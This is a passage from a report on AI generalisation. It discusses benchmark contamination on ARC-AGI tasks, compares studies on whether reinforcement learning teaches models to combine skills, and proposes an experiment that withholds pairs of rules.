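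The advantage of a new format doesn't last long, though. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games after hiding the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers. It still couldn't exclude contamination, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like the later Astra, were released after the games and might recognise one from its appearance or the way it responds.

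In earlier versions of ARC-AGI, the public and private tasks were so similar that training on the public ones prepared models well for the private ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test generalisation must make their private tasks differ in kind from the public ones.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers choose what the model is trained on. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, and their results seem to conflict.

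*OMEGA*, the set of mathematics problems mentioned at the start, supports the more pessimistic answer. Its problems come from templates in areas such as geometry, algebra and logic. Qwen models were trained on separate skills, then tested on problems that required those skills together. Reinforcement learning clearly helped with harder versions of familiar problems. It helped much less with new combinations of skills, and hardly at all when a problem needed an unfamiliar strategy.

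Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters so that the model couldn't have seen them before, and first taught it each operation separately. They then trained it to apply one operation to the result of another, rewarding correct final answers.

Afterwards the model could chain operations in combinations it hadn't practised, including chains of more than two. The ability carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already had the basic skills for it. Training on the same data by imitation, without reinforcement learning, produced none of these abilities. The small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* also learned letter operations by imitation, and they too had failed on new combinations.

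The two results conflict less than they first appear to. In *OMEGA*, the models learned each skill in isolation and had to combine them for the first time in the test. Yuan and colleagues' model had practised combining skills, though not in the particular combinations tested. Perhaps a model needs practice at combining some skills before it can combine others.

If so, the two readings of the ARC-AGI-2 scores could both be true. Training on thousands of ARC-like puzzles would be practice for the test, and it could also teach a model to combine rules it had never seen together. The developer's intention would not change what the model learned.

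The evidence that later models learned to generalise is strongest for tasks where one operation follows another. A model can't solve *OMEGA*'s problems one skill at a time, so they are a closer match for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles whose rules interact. The evidence may therefore not extend to those puzzles, which matter most here.

One could test this directly by using reinforcement learning to train an open model on ARC-like puzzles with interacting rules, while withholding certain pairs of rules. The model might practise puzzles in which an outline's colour decides where a shape goes, and others in which the number of holes in a shape decides its colour, but never both in one grid. If it then solved the invented puzzle from the beginning of the report about as well as puzzles with familiar pairs, it would have learned to combine rules. If its accuracy fell by 30 points, as it did for Gangloff and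 Hůla's network, its earlier success would have depended on having practised the right pairs.
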